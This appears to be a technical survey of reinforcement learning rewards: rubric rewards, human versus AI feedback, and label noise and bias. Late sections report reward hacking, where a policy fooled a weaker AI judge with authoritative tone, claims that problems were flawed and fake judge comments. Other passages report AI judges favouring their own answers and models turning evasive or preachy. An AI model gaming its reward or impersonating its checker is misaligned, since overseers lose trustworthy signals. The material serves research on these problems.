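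Pres and colleagues point out that RLVR and RLHF both maximise the expected value of a reward that comes from outside the policy. Unlike RLHF, RLVR gets this reward from a checking program, which doesn't estimate what anyone would prefer or become less accurate as the policy's style changes. The program can still be a poor test of the task, for example if its test cases miss a bug.

Many tasks have no program that can check the answer. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, gives mathematics and competition programming as typical verifiable tasks and writing a research report as a typical unverifiable one. There is no single correct report, but people can usually list things that a good one should contain.

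### Rubric rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate rubric for every prompt. A strong model, o3-mini or GPT-4o, reads the question and a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. Each must make sense on its own, so that a judge can check it without specialist knowledge. The model labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers give these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrase each pitfall as a mistake to avoid, so an answer earns the weight by avoiding it.

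If c is 1 for a criterion that the judge marks as met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

r(y) = sum of (weight · c) / sum of weights.

Suppose someone asks how to treat a small burn, and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises cooling the burn under running water (essential) | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Explains when to see a doctor (important) | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
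| Explains why cooling helps (optional) | 0.3 | Met | Met |
| Avoids recommending ice (pitfall) | 0.9 | Met | Not met |
| **Reward** | 2.9 in total | 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76 | 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69 |

The weights determine how much credit on one criterion can offset a loss on another. Answer 2 gives harmful advice but loses only 0.31 for it, and recovers most of the difference by mentioning a doctor. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for questions about images, any pitfall cancels the credit for everything else, so Answer 2 would get 0. Answer 1 would get 1.3 out of the 2.0 points available for the other three criteria, or 0.65. *V-Rubrics* then averages the rubric score with a 0-or-1 reward for the correct final answer, using a weight that the developer chooses.

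Over many answers, the average reward in the formula of Gunjal and colleagues is

E[r(y)] = sum of (weight · P(judge marks the criterion as met)) / sum of weights.

Training with a rubric reward maximises a total based on the judge's marks, again with an optional KL penalty. Those marks may not reflect whether an answer really meets the criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore calls the total a proxy objective.

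The formula also suggests which criteria will improve first. Gunjal and colleagues train with GRPO on groups of 16 answers. If all 16 answers fail a criterion, it adds nothing to any answer's score, so it has no effect on the update, however large its weight. In *Autorubric*, criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some about content and facts remained unmet, possibly because the model almost never met them by chance.

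### Does the checklist help?

Gunjal and colleagues compared using rubrics with simply asking a judge for a score from 1 to 10, which is close to direct RLAIF. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others. HealthBench is a test made of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers (SFT) | 20.4% |
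| Judge's score | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Judge's score guided by a rubric, written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge's score guided by a rubric, written by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Judge's score guided by a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Rubrics raised the score from 23.9% to 35.9%, but showing the judge a reference answer achieved about two-thirds of that gain. A rubric written without the reference answer did no better than the reference answer alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the judge what the answer to a particular prompt should say, and a checklist is one good way to do that. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt, such as asking for a concise and correct response, worked poorly.

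HealthBench also favours rubric methods because it grades answers with rubrics. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is a more independent test. The best rubric method beat the plain score there by up to 7% in relative terms.

In the most successful version, shown in the last three rows of the table, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one score from 1 to 10. Across their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better than a weighted sum of separate marks, and they describe fixed weights as potentially brittle. The sum is easier to inspect, though, because a developer can see which criteria an answer lost points on. A single score doesn't show how much weight the judge gave each criterion.

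### Between checking and preference

Gunjal and colleagues describe rubrics as a middle ground between RLVR and preference rankings. If a rubric's only criterion is that the final answer is correct, and a program checks it, the formula above becomes exactly the RLVR reward. A reward model has no written criteria, so it has to learn them from comparisons, and it may learn the wrong ones, such as that longer answers are better.

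In the middle ground, whether to state the standard explicitly and who applies it are separate choices. A rubric states the standard but doesn't determine who applies it. For example, a rubric in Lambert's textbook for a museum exhibition of mysterious ancient objects requires exactly five objects, which a simple program could almost check. It also asks for engaging language that stimulates curiosity, which needs a judge. Writing down the language criterion makes it easier to inspect but no more verifiable.

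*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a judge only for criteria that depend on meaning. When a criterion requires something definite, such as an option letter or a time, a program extracts it from the answer and checks it. The judge's errors therefore affect less of the reward, but the reward still depends on choosing the right criteria.

### Judges in recent models

*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a model that searches for sources and writes long answers with citations. The model trains on a weighted rubric score, and the rubrics evolve during training. *DR Tulu* argues that concrete criteria leave less room for a judge's biases and give more consistent scores across runs.

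Developers often combine the rubric score with other rewards. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has a judge mark each criterion from 0 to 4 and takes the weighted average, but this makes up only half of the reward. Format and citation quality contribute 20% each, and use of the search tool contributes the remaining 10%. The policy maximises the total, and a report that fails every criterion can still receive up to half of it.

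Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, combines self-judging, rubrics and RLVR. Programs check its answers to mathematics and coding tasks. For creative writing and other open-ended tasks, K2 compares its own answers in pairs and ranks them against several rubrics. Some rubrics describe the assistant's general values, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and people wrote others for particular instructions. Moonshot also uses rubrics to filter the examples of tool use it generates. A judge checks each attempt against the task's rubric, and only successful attempts become training data.

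The reinforcement learning objective has a familiar target. For each prompt, training tries to make

τ · log(policy(y) / previous policy(y))

equal to the answer's reward minus the average reward of the sampled answers. If it succeeded exactly, the new policy would have the form of the RLHF optimum, with τ in the role of β and the previous policy as the reference. Only the source of the reward has changed, to K2's own ranking or a program's check.

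Moonshot first trained K2 to judge on a mixture of open and in-house preference data. Moonshot then kept updating the judge during reinforcement learning with results from tasks that programs can check, so that the judge would not stay fixed while the policy improved, which is a problem in self-rewarding. This approach relies on the assumption that learning to recognise a correct proof or a working program also makes a model better at judging an essay.

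## Do models trained on AI feedback match those trained on human feedback?

RLHF and RLAIF have objectives of the same form, but one may still produce a better model than the other. Finding out requires training a model with each method, keeping everything except the source of the labels as similar as possible, and asking people which model's answers they prefer.

On summaries and short dialogues, human raters have liked models trained on AI feedback about as much as models trained on human feedback. There is less evidence on harder tasks. Most of it concerns reward models rather than the policies trained with them, and it favours using both human and AI labels.

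### The direct comparison

In the best-known experiment, from 2023 and 2024, Lee and colleagues at Google trained two policies from the same fine-tuned version of PaLM 2 Extra-Small. One learned from a reward model fitted to human labels, and the other from a reward model fitted to PaLM 2 Large's labels for the same pairs.

Raters saw a prompt with answers from several policies and ranked the answers from best to worst, with no ties. Three people rated each of the roughly 2,000 sets of answers across all the experiments. The table shows how often raters preferred the first policy named in each row. The corrected figures estimate what the rate would have been if both answers had been the same length.

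| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against the fine-tuned baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against the fine-tuned baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

None of the uncorrected differences between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant, but a real gap of two or three points could easily go unnoticed in a sample of this size. Raters preferred both policies' summaries to the human-written ones in the dataset, 79% of the time for RLAIF and 80% for RLHF.

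Length accounts for much of the improvement over the baseline on summaries. The RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and the RLHF summaries 161, compared with 132 for the baseline. Correcting for length reduces RLAIF's lead over an even split from 21 points to 9. The correction is rough because it relies on a simple statistical model of how length affects raters' choices, but it shrinks RLAIF's and RLHF's leads by the same amount, so it hardly changes the comparison between them.

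AI feedback also helped select the RLHF policy. For each policy, the researchers picked four promising checkpoints from the training run, had a model judge them against the baseline, and read a dozen examples themselves before choosing one.

Lee and colleagues also read the summaries side by side. The RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details that were not in the post, such as the author's age. The RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a question that was not in the post. But when raters scored 70 examples blind for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the difference between the policies was not significant, so these patterns may not hold more widely.

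### Labellers no better than the policy

Lee and colleagues tested whether RLAIF works only when the labeller is stronger than the policy. They used PaLM 2 Extra-Small for both, instead of labelling with the much larger PaLM 2 Large. In 68% of comparisons, raters preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's, compared with 71% when PaLM 2 Large was the labeller, and the difference was not quite significant. After correction for length, both figures were 59%. This is surprising, because the small model's labels matched people's preferences much less often than the large model's did.

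Direct RLAIF, which uses the judge's score as the reward, did even better with the same small model. Raters preferred its summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time (65% after correction) and to those of the policy trained with a reward model 60% of the time (56% after correction).

On helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF beat the baseline 66% of the time. The judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, so the model improved with no outside judgement except the instructions in the judge's prompt. At least on this task, a model can apparently recognise a better answer than it usually writes.

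### Harmlessness and evasive answers

AI feedback did better than human feedback on harmlessness. Many pairs of answers were equally safe and hard to rank, so Lee and colleagues had raters mark each answer separately as harmless or harmful. Raters marked 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers as harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. After correcting for length, the gap was about the same, with 91% for RLAIF and 78% for RLHF.

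The harmless rate doesn't measure whether answers are useful. A model that refused every request would score 100%, so part of the lead could come from more frequent refusals.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare answers from Anthropic's models and turned their choices into Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The models trained with AI labels for harm scored higher on harmlessness than an older model trained on human labels for both qualities. The model whose AI labeller reasoned step by step scored slightly higher on harmlessness and slightly lower on helpfulness than the one whose labeller did not.

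But the crowdworkers had a new instruction to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The people who labelled the older model's training data had no such instruction, and that model often gave evasive answers. The researchers had meanwhile revised their AI labeller's principles to discourage preachy and overreactive answers. The test therefore rewarded a quality that only the new models had been trained for. It shows that the new procedure produced a model closer to what Anthropic now wanted, but not that AI labels are better than human labels collected under the same instruction. The models also had different starting points, since only the new ones were first trained on revised answers.

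Both results also rely on human labels from the same source, Anthropic's earlier work on a helpful and harmless assistant. Lee and colleagues took their harmlessness comparisons from that work, and the older model in *Constitutional AI* used its method. So AI feedback has outperformed one early approach to collecting human labels for harm, but people with better instructions might have produced better labels.

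### Was the labeller just a better teacher?

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Many open models of the time, such as Zephyr, learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on preferences from GPT-4, a stronger model. The improvement in the preference stage might therefore come from using GPT-4 rather than from training on preferences. If so, a developer could get it more simply by fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers.

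The test used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, to train several base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. One version of each model was trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. Another was trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of them, and then trained with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%. A third was trained to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

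AI feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5 in most cases. But imitating GPT-4 alone did as well or better for every base model. Once models had been trained to imitate GPT-4, training them on its preferences improved them little or not at all. The same pattern appeared when Claude replaced GPT-4 as teacher, labeller and evaluator.

The same model, with the same prompt, supplied the training preferences and graded the results. This should have favoured AI feedback, so the success of plain imitation is more striking.

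The reinforcement learning algorithm mattered too. With a Mistral model, DPO on GPT-4's preferences added 14.4 points to the win rate, while the best of five PPO runs added only 3.4. Sharma and colleagues suspect that their limited computing budget reduced PPO's gain.

So did the base model. Llama 7B gained little from AI feedback, and the researchers checked whether its own poor answers were to blame by swapping the preference data between models:

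| Model in training | Pairs built from Llama 7B's answers | Pairs built from Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Better pairs raised each model's score by less than 3 points, while the gap between the models was over 20 points. Some models may be less able to learn from preferences.

Imitating a strong teacher can work better than training on feedback because the RLHF optimum only reweights the reference model's answers. If that model is weak, feedback mostly selects among weak answers. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, suppose a strong teacher gives the harmful answer 5% of the time, the evasive one 15% and the reasoned refusal 80%.

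| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Perfect feedback on the original model, β = 1 | 1.06 |
| Perfect feedback on the original model, β = 0.5 | 1.59 |
| Perfect feedback on the original model, β = 0.25 | 1.94 |
| Imitating the teacher | 1.75 |
| Imitating the teacher, then perfect feedback, β = 1 | 1.92 |

Imitation beats feedback unless β is low, and a low β is risky when the reward contains errors. At β = 1, feedback adds 0.56 to the original model but only 0.17 to the one that has already copied the teacher, which has less left to gain. Sharma and colleagues make the same point with a simulation of 100 possible answers. The student rarely tried the best answers, so it could not learn from the labels to prefer them.

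This objection may weaken one of the Google results, the 71% win rate over the baseline. Lee and colleagues did not try fine-tuning their policy on PaLM 2 Large's own summaries, which might have done as well. But the objection can't explain the dialogue result with a single checkpoint, because the policy had no stronger model to learn from. It also doesn't count against the tie between RLAIF and RLHF, because both had the same baseline.

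Sharma and colleagues did not train any models on human preferences, and they warn against applying their conclusion to RLHF. People may prefer long, detailed answers that they would not bother to write themselves. Comparing answers is also easier for people than writing them, but a language model can need more computation to compare two answers than to write one, because it has to read both first. Imitation is therefore a much stronger alternative to AI feedback than to human feedback. But it needs a teacher better than the student, which developers of the most capable models may not have.

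### What labels cost

If the results are similar, cost is a strong reason to use AI labels. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a GPT-4 label was about 11 times cheaper than a human one. Their estimate compared only list prices and left out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the labelling system.

The price gap has since grown. Lambert's 2026 prices are $1 or more for a human preference and less than a cent for an AI one, at least a hundredfold difference, and human preferences can cost more than $10 per prompt. Even at $1 each, labelling the 92,000 pairs in the summary dataset would cost $92,000 with people, compared with under $920 with a model. Lambert recommends that anyone starting out try AI feedback first, but expects larger projects to add human feedback eventually.

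### Using both kinds of label

The simplest way to combine human and AI feedback is to train one reward model on both kinds of labels. When Lee and colleagues did this, raters preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time, compared with 74% when they used human labels alone. The difference was not significant, but adding AI labels clearly did not improve the results much. They suggest that other combinations might work better, such as training on AI feedback first and then collecting human comparisons of the improved policy's answers.

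Pooling treats every pair alike, although a model probably labels most pairs well and only some badly. Later projects try to use human labels where they help most. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), which Lambert cites, Miranda and colleagues learn which pairs should go to people and which to a model. Lambert says such work suggests that it is best for people to label a set of difficult pairs and a model to label the rest, especially when the evaluation covers reasoning as well as chat.

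*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) identifies the difficult pairs after the model has labelled everything. A reward model's scores point to pairs the labelling model probably got wrong, people correct those, and the cycle repeats. The aim is to match the results of full human labelling with far less human work. Its tests used the same kinds of summaries and assistant dialogues as the Google experiment, so they don't show how well the method works on harder material.

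A strong AI judge can also support a reward model trained on human preferences. Such reward models take little compute to run but are unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. A strong judge that can reason handles those inputs better but needs much more compute. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the reward model by default and calls the judge only when the reward model is uncertain. Unlike *RLTHF*, which reduces the human judgement needed before reinforcement learning, this method reduces the use of the AI judge during it.

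### Harder tasks and newer models

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares human and AI labels on a wider range of tasks. The project collected 40 million existing preference pairs and kept 26 million to train a family of reward models. People checked a small share of the pairs. Whenever the current reward model got one of these wrong, the pipeline fetched up to eight similar unchecked pairs. It fetched fewer when the model was right, for example four at 60% confidence and one at 90%. A group of language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

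The Skywork researchers also compared ways of filtering new data for a reward model, judging each by the model's average benchmark score. Filtering by language models alone raised the score by only 0.1 points, which could be noise, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised their result by a further 0.9 points. In another test, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs that came without human labels did not improve on the starting model.

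These results seem to favour people strongly, but it mattered a great deal how the people worked:

| How people labelled | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| Saw only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also saw model-written notes and guidelines for the pair | 72.1 |
| Also followed a strict protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The three groups of labels covered different pairs, and the researchers had found that this alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided people may therefore be due only to the difference in pairs. Most of the benefit came when people had guidelines and tools, including language models that could run code for them. People still had to make the final decision, but the best "human" labels in this project were partly the work of AI.

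The experiment covers one round of filtering and measures only reward models. Lee and colleagues found that a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. The Skywork researchers suggest that the language models they used as labellers may have been too weak.

Scores on JudgeBench, a test of difficult answer pairs, support that suggestion. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each of three models from the Skywork comparison picked the better answer.

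| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 59.8 |
| o3-mini as judge, high reasoning effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 86.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 80.0 |

GPT-4o would be a poor labeller for this material. The Skywork reward model, which was trained on human-guided labels, did much better despite being much smaller. But o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, beat both on reasoning and coding. Longer reasoning made it a better judge, as its average was only 74.8 at low effort. These models are now old, and stronger judges may have narrowed or removed the remaining gap on knowledge.

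Predicting what people like is a separate skill. On a benchmark of real human preferences, GPT-4o chose the same answer as people 67.7% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.3%, while the Skywork model reached 77.3%. Human labels may stay useful longest on questions of taste, where better reasoning doesn't reveal which answer people would choose.

Companies' practices are harder to observe than published research. Lambert writes that model-written answers have largely replaced human ones for supervised fine-tuning, but leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some published recipes, including NVIDIA's, combine human preferences with feedback from models. Lambert also notes that no study has focused on the right balance between the two for RLHF across a broad range of tasks.

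## How do the errors in human and AI feedback differ?

Two sets of labels can contain different errors even if the models trained on them are equally popular. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has a lot of noise but little bias, and that the opposite is true of AI preference data. Noise means errors that vary randomly from one label to the next, and bias means errors that consistently lean the same way.

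The evidence supports most of this rule, but human labels are more biased than it suggests. The difference between noise and bias matters because collecting more labels reduces only noise, and a policy trained heavily on a biased reward learns to exploit the bias.

### Why the kind of error matters

Suppose one answer in every pair is better. People pick it 75% of the time on every kind of prompt, and their mistakes are independent. An AI labeller always picks it on 80% of prompts and never on the other 20%, perhaps because they involve a subject it handles badly. The table shows how often a majority vote picks the better answer.

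| Labels per pair | People | AI labeller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 80% |
| 3 | 84% | 80% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% |
| 9 | 95% | 80% |

With one label per pair, the AI labeller is more accurate than people. With five labels per pair, people are correct about 90% of the time, while the AI labeller repeats its mistakes on the same fifth of prompts. A reward model that fits many similar pairs gets a benefit similar to that of extra labels, even with one label per pair.

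The gap widens when a policy trains on these labels. Suppose that the policy starts by giving the better and the worse answer equally often, and that the AI labeller is 75% confident in each choice. Both sets of labels then imply a reward gap of log 3, or 1.10, but the AI labels put the gap the wrong way round on a fifth of prompts. If the reward model learns these gaps exactly, the best policy gives the better answer this often:

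| KL penalty strength | Human labels | AI labels, all prompts | AI labels, misjudged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| β = 1 | 75% | 65% | 25% |
| β = 0.5 | 90% | 74% | 10% |
| β = 0.25 | 99% | 79% | 1% |

Weakening the penalty brings the policy trained on human labels close to perfect. The average for the policy trained on AI labels also rises, but it can't pass 80%, and that policy almost stops giving the better answer on the prompts the AI misjudged.

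Real labels are harder to sort into these two types. Two people who are each right 75% of the time would agree on 62.5% of pairs if their errors were independent. InstructGPT's labellers agreed on about 73%, which would correspond to 84% accuracy under the same assumption. But people misled by the same answer also agree with each other, so you can't tell from an agreement rate how much bias there is. AI labels have some noise too. For example, if a labeller favours the first answer it sees and the order is random, the resulting errors look random.

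### Bias in human labels

A bias in human labels can carry over to the model trained on them. Bai and colleagues report that, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, Anthropic's early assistant often refused to answer controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. Collecting more labels under the same instructions would have trained the reward model to favor evasive answers more reliably.

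People can also reward an answer for seeming good. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that tend to earn language models undeserved reward. It cites *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2025), which found that RLHF can encourage answers that are convincing but factually wrong.

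Some human labels may not express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for cases where one person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, where people score a model's answers, one person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. Ratings of similar items by the same person differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

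In PluriHarms, these swings seem to lean toward lower harm ratings, so averaging would not remove them. The less consistent half of the raters judged prompts about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern may be a ceiling effect, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

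Developers could not easily have screened out the inconsistent raters in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation. Inconsistency also seems to depend on the question. People probably have more stable views when one answer is plainly better than when they have to judge whether a reply on a contested topic is balanced or evasive. The questions that matter most for a model's values may therefore get the least reliable labels.

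### Bias in AI labels

The best-studied bias of AI judges is self-preference, a tendency to favour their own answers. A model may give its own answers higher scores because they are better, so the difference in scores mixes bias with quality, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids this by comparing the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the average rank the same answer gets from other judges.

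Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks where a program could determine the correct verdict. Twelve models wrote answers and then judged all the answers against a list of criteria, such as "no commas" or passing a particular software test. The researchers measured how often each judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They then divided each judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

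| Judge | Following instructions (IFEval) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Medical chat (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |

Self-preference varies widely by model and task. Most judges showed it on code, but Llama 4 Maverick judged its own medical answers more harshly than other models' answers. Most of the ratios for following instructions are too uncertain to distinguish from 1. The medical ratios are also less certain because no program can check those answers, so the reference was a majority vote of five models.

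GPT-5 had by far the highest ratio on code, even though 97% of its verdicts there were correct, more than for any other judge. A judge that is accurate overall can therefore still be unreliable about its own mistakes. Favouritism is one possible cause, but a model may also misunderstand a problem in the same way when it writes a program and when it checks it. In either case, if the judge marks a failed criterion as met, the faulty answer gets the same reward as a correct one, so training does not discourage it.

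Standard RLAIF avoids part of the self-preference problem, because both answers in a pair usually come from the same policy, so neither has an advantage from being the judge's own. Self-preference matters more in self-rewarding training and in datasets like UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored some of its own answers as well as other models' answers. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was significantly stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked criteria or gave a score.

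A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. Voting cancels only the errors that the judges don't share, and models from different companies may share quite a few. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews research showing that judges also favour other models from their own family, and even unrelated models that behave like them.

People and models are both biased toward longer text. Human raters in Google's comparison of RLHF with RLAIF preferred longer summaries. Gao and colleagues also saw policies in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

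### Values that come from the base model

A reward model can have biases that come from neither human nor AI labellers. Developers build it from an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that the reward model keeps some of the original model's biases.

In one study, reward models scored every token in their vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

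The same difference between Llama and Gemma appeared across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. When a question asked for something good, reward models built on Llama ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", higher than those built on Gemma did. The Gemma ones gave higher ranks to words associated with communion, such as "love" and "friends". The original Llama and Gemma models already differed this way in the probabilities they gave these words, before any preference training.

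Christian and colleagues tested whether labels could remove the gap between Llama and Gemma reward models by training their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Roughly 100,000 pairs from another dataset greatly reduced it, but models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team had used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

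Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, and one-word replies are a narrow test, but the result still qualifies the claim that human data has little bias. Preference pairs mostly concern ordinary requests, so they provide little information about many questions of value. On those questions, the base model's leanings help determine the reward, and they would do so even if the human labels were perfect.

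In RLAIF, this influence can enter twice, through the labeller and through the reward model. A judge that scores answers directly removes the need for a separate reward model, but it also leaves no new preference data to offset the judge's biases.

### What optimisation does to noise and bias

All these errors become more serious when a policy trains against them. Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model (the "gold model") as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked them with the gold model.

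The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

gold score = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. The score peaks when d = exp(a/b − 1). If training continues, the formula predicts that all the gains will be gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation before the gold score fell. More labels helped as well.

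The labels in this experiment had no errors, because they always matched the gold model's preferences. The damage came from the proxy imitating the gold model imperfectly, especially on unfamiliar text. For example, a proxy might learn to reward longer answers because they were better in its training data, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

Gao and colleagues also work out what noise alone would do. Suppose that the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

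variance of the true reward / (variance of the true reward + variance of the noise)

points of true reward. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Noise wastes part of the effort in this model, but it never makes the true reward fall. The fall in the experiment must therefore have had another cause, such as consistent errors on unfamiliar text.

A recent experiment suggests that training can tolerate a lot of noise in the labels themselves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

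√ min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K is larger than about log M, letting the policy move further risks exploiting the proxy's errors without much hope of a real gain. Extra labels raise the limit slowly. Ignoring constants, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about a quarter.

The researchers then added noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels, mostly in close comparisons. The gain still followed the same trend, although the fit was slightly worse. In their theory, too, noisy labels lead to the same growth rate as perfect ones, but the pattern may take more comparisons to appear.

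Neither experiment tested a biased labeller, since both defined the gold model's preferences as correct. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. If people's labels differ from what they want, a policy can also exploit that difference, even if the reward model predicts the labels perfectly.

In the Constitutional AI experiments, the policies trained on human and AI labels for harm both seem to have taken a fault in their own reward to an extreme. The policy trained on AI labels eventually became preachy and added stock reassurances. When asked whether white people are superior, it firmly rejected the idea, then told the user that they were valued and worthy exactly as they were. The policy trained on human labels got lower harmlessness ratings late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it had become increasingly evasive, which raters had been instructed to mark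 down. Replacing human labels with AI labels therefore seems to have changed the fault without removing it.

### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a policy directly against an AI judge. The policy was a supervised fine-tuned version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The policy attempted competition-style mathematics problems. The judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the share of favourable votes became the reward. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

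The policy was initially slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems but soon became better. After that, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to whether answers were right. Taking eight votes reduced the judge's random errors but did not correct the mistakes it made every time.

The policy used fairly crude tricks. It wrote in an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed, and added comments that appeared to come from the judge. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by the 60% mark nearly all of them did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

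These tricks also carried over to new problems. The gap between the reward on training problems and on unseen ones was much smaller with the judge than with a program that checked answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to the problem. If so, a policy could learn to exploit a judge from fairly few prompts and then do it on any prompt.

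In a preliminary test, the judge instead chose the better of two solutions, as in standard RLAIF, and the policy learned to exploit the judge even faster. Asking for solutions in short numbered steps also made the problem worse.

### Adding an opposing critic

Debate did help. In this version, the policy also learned to play a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. If the solver earned a reward of r, the critic earned 1 − r.

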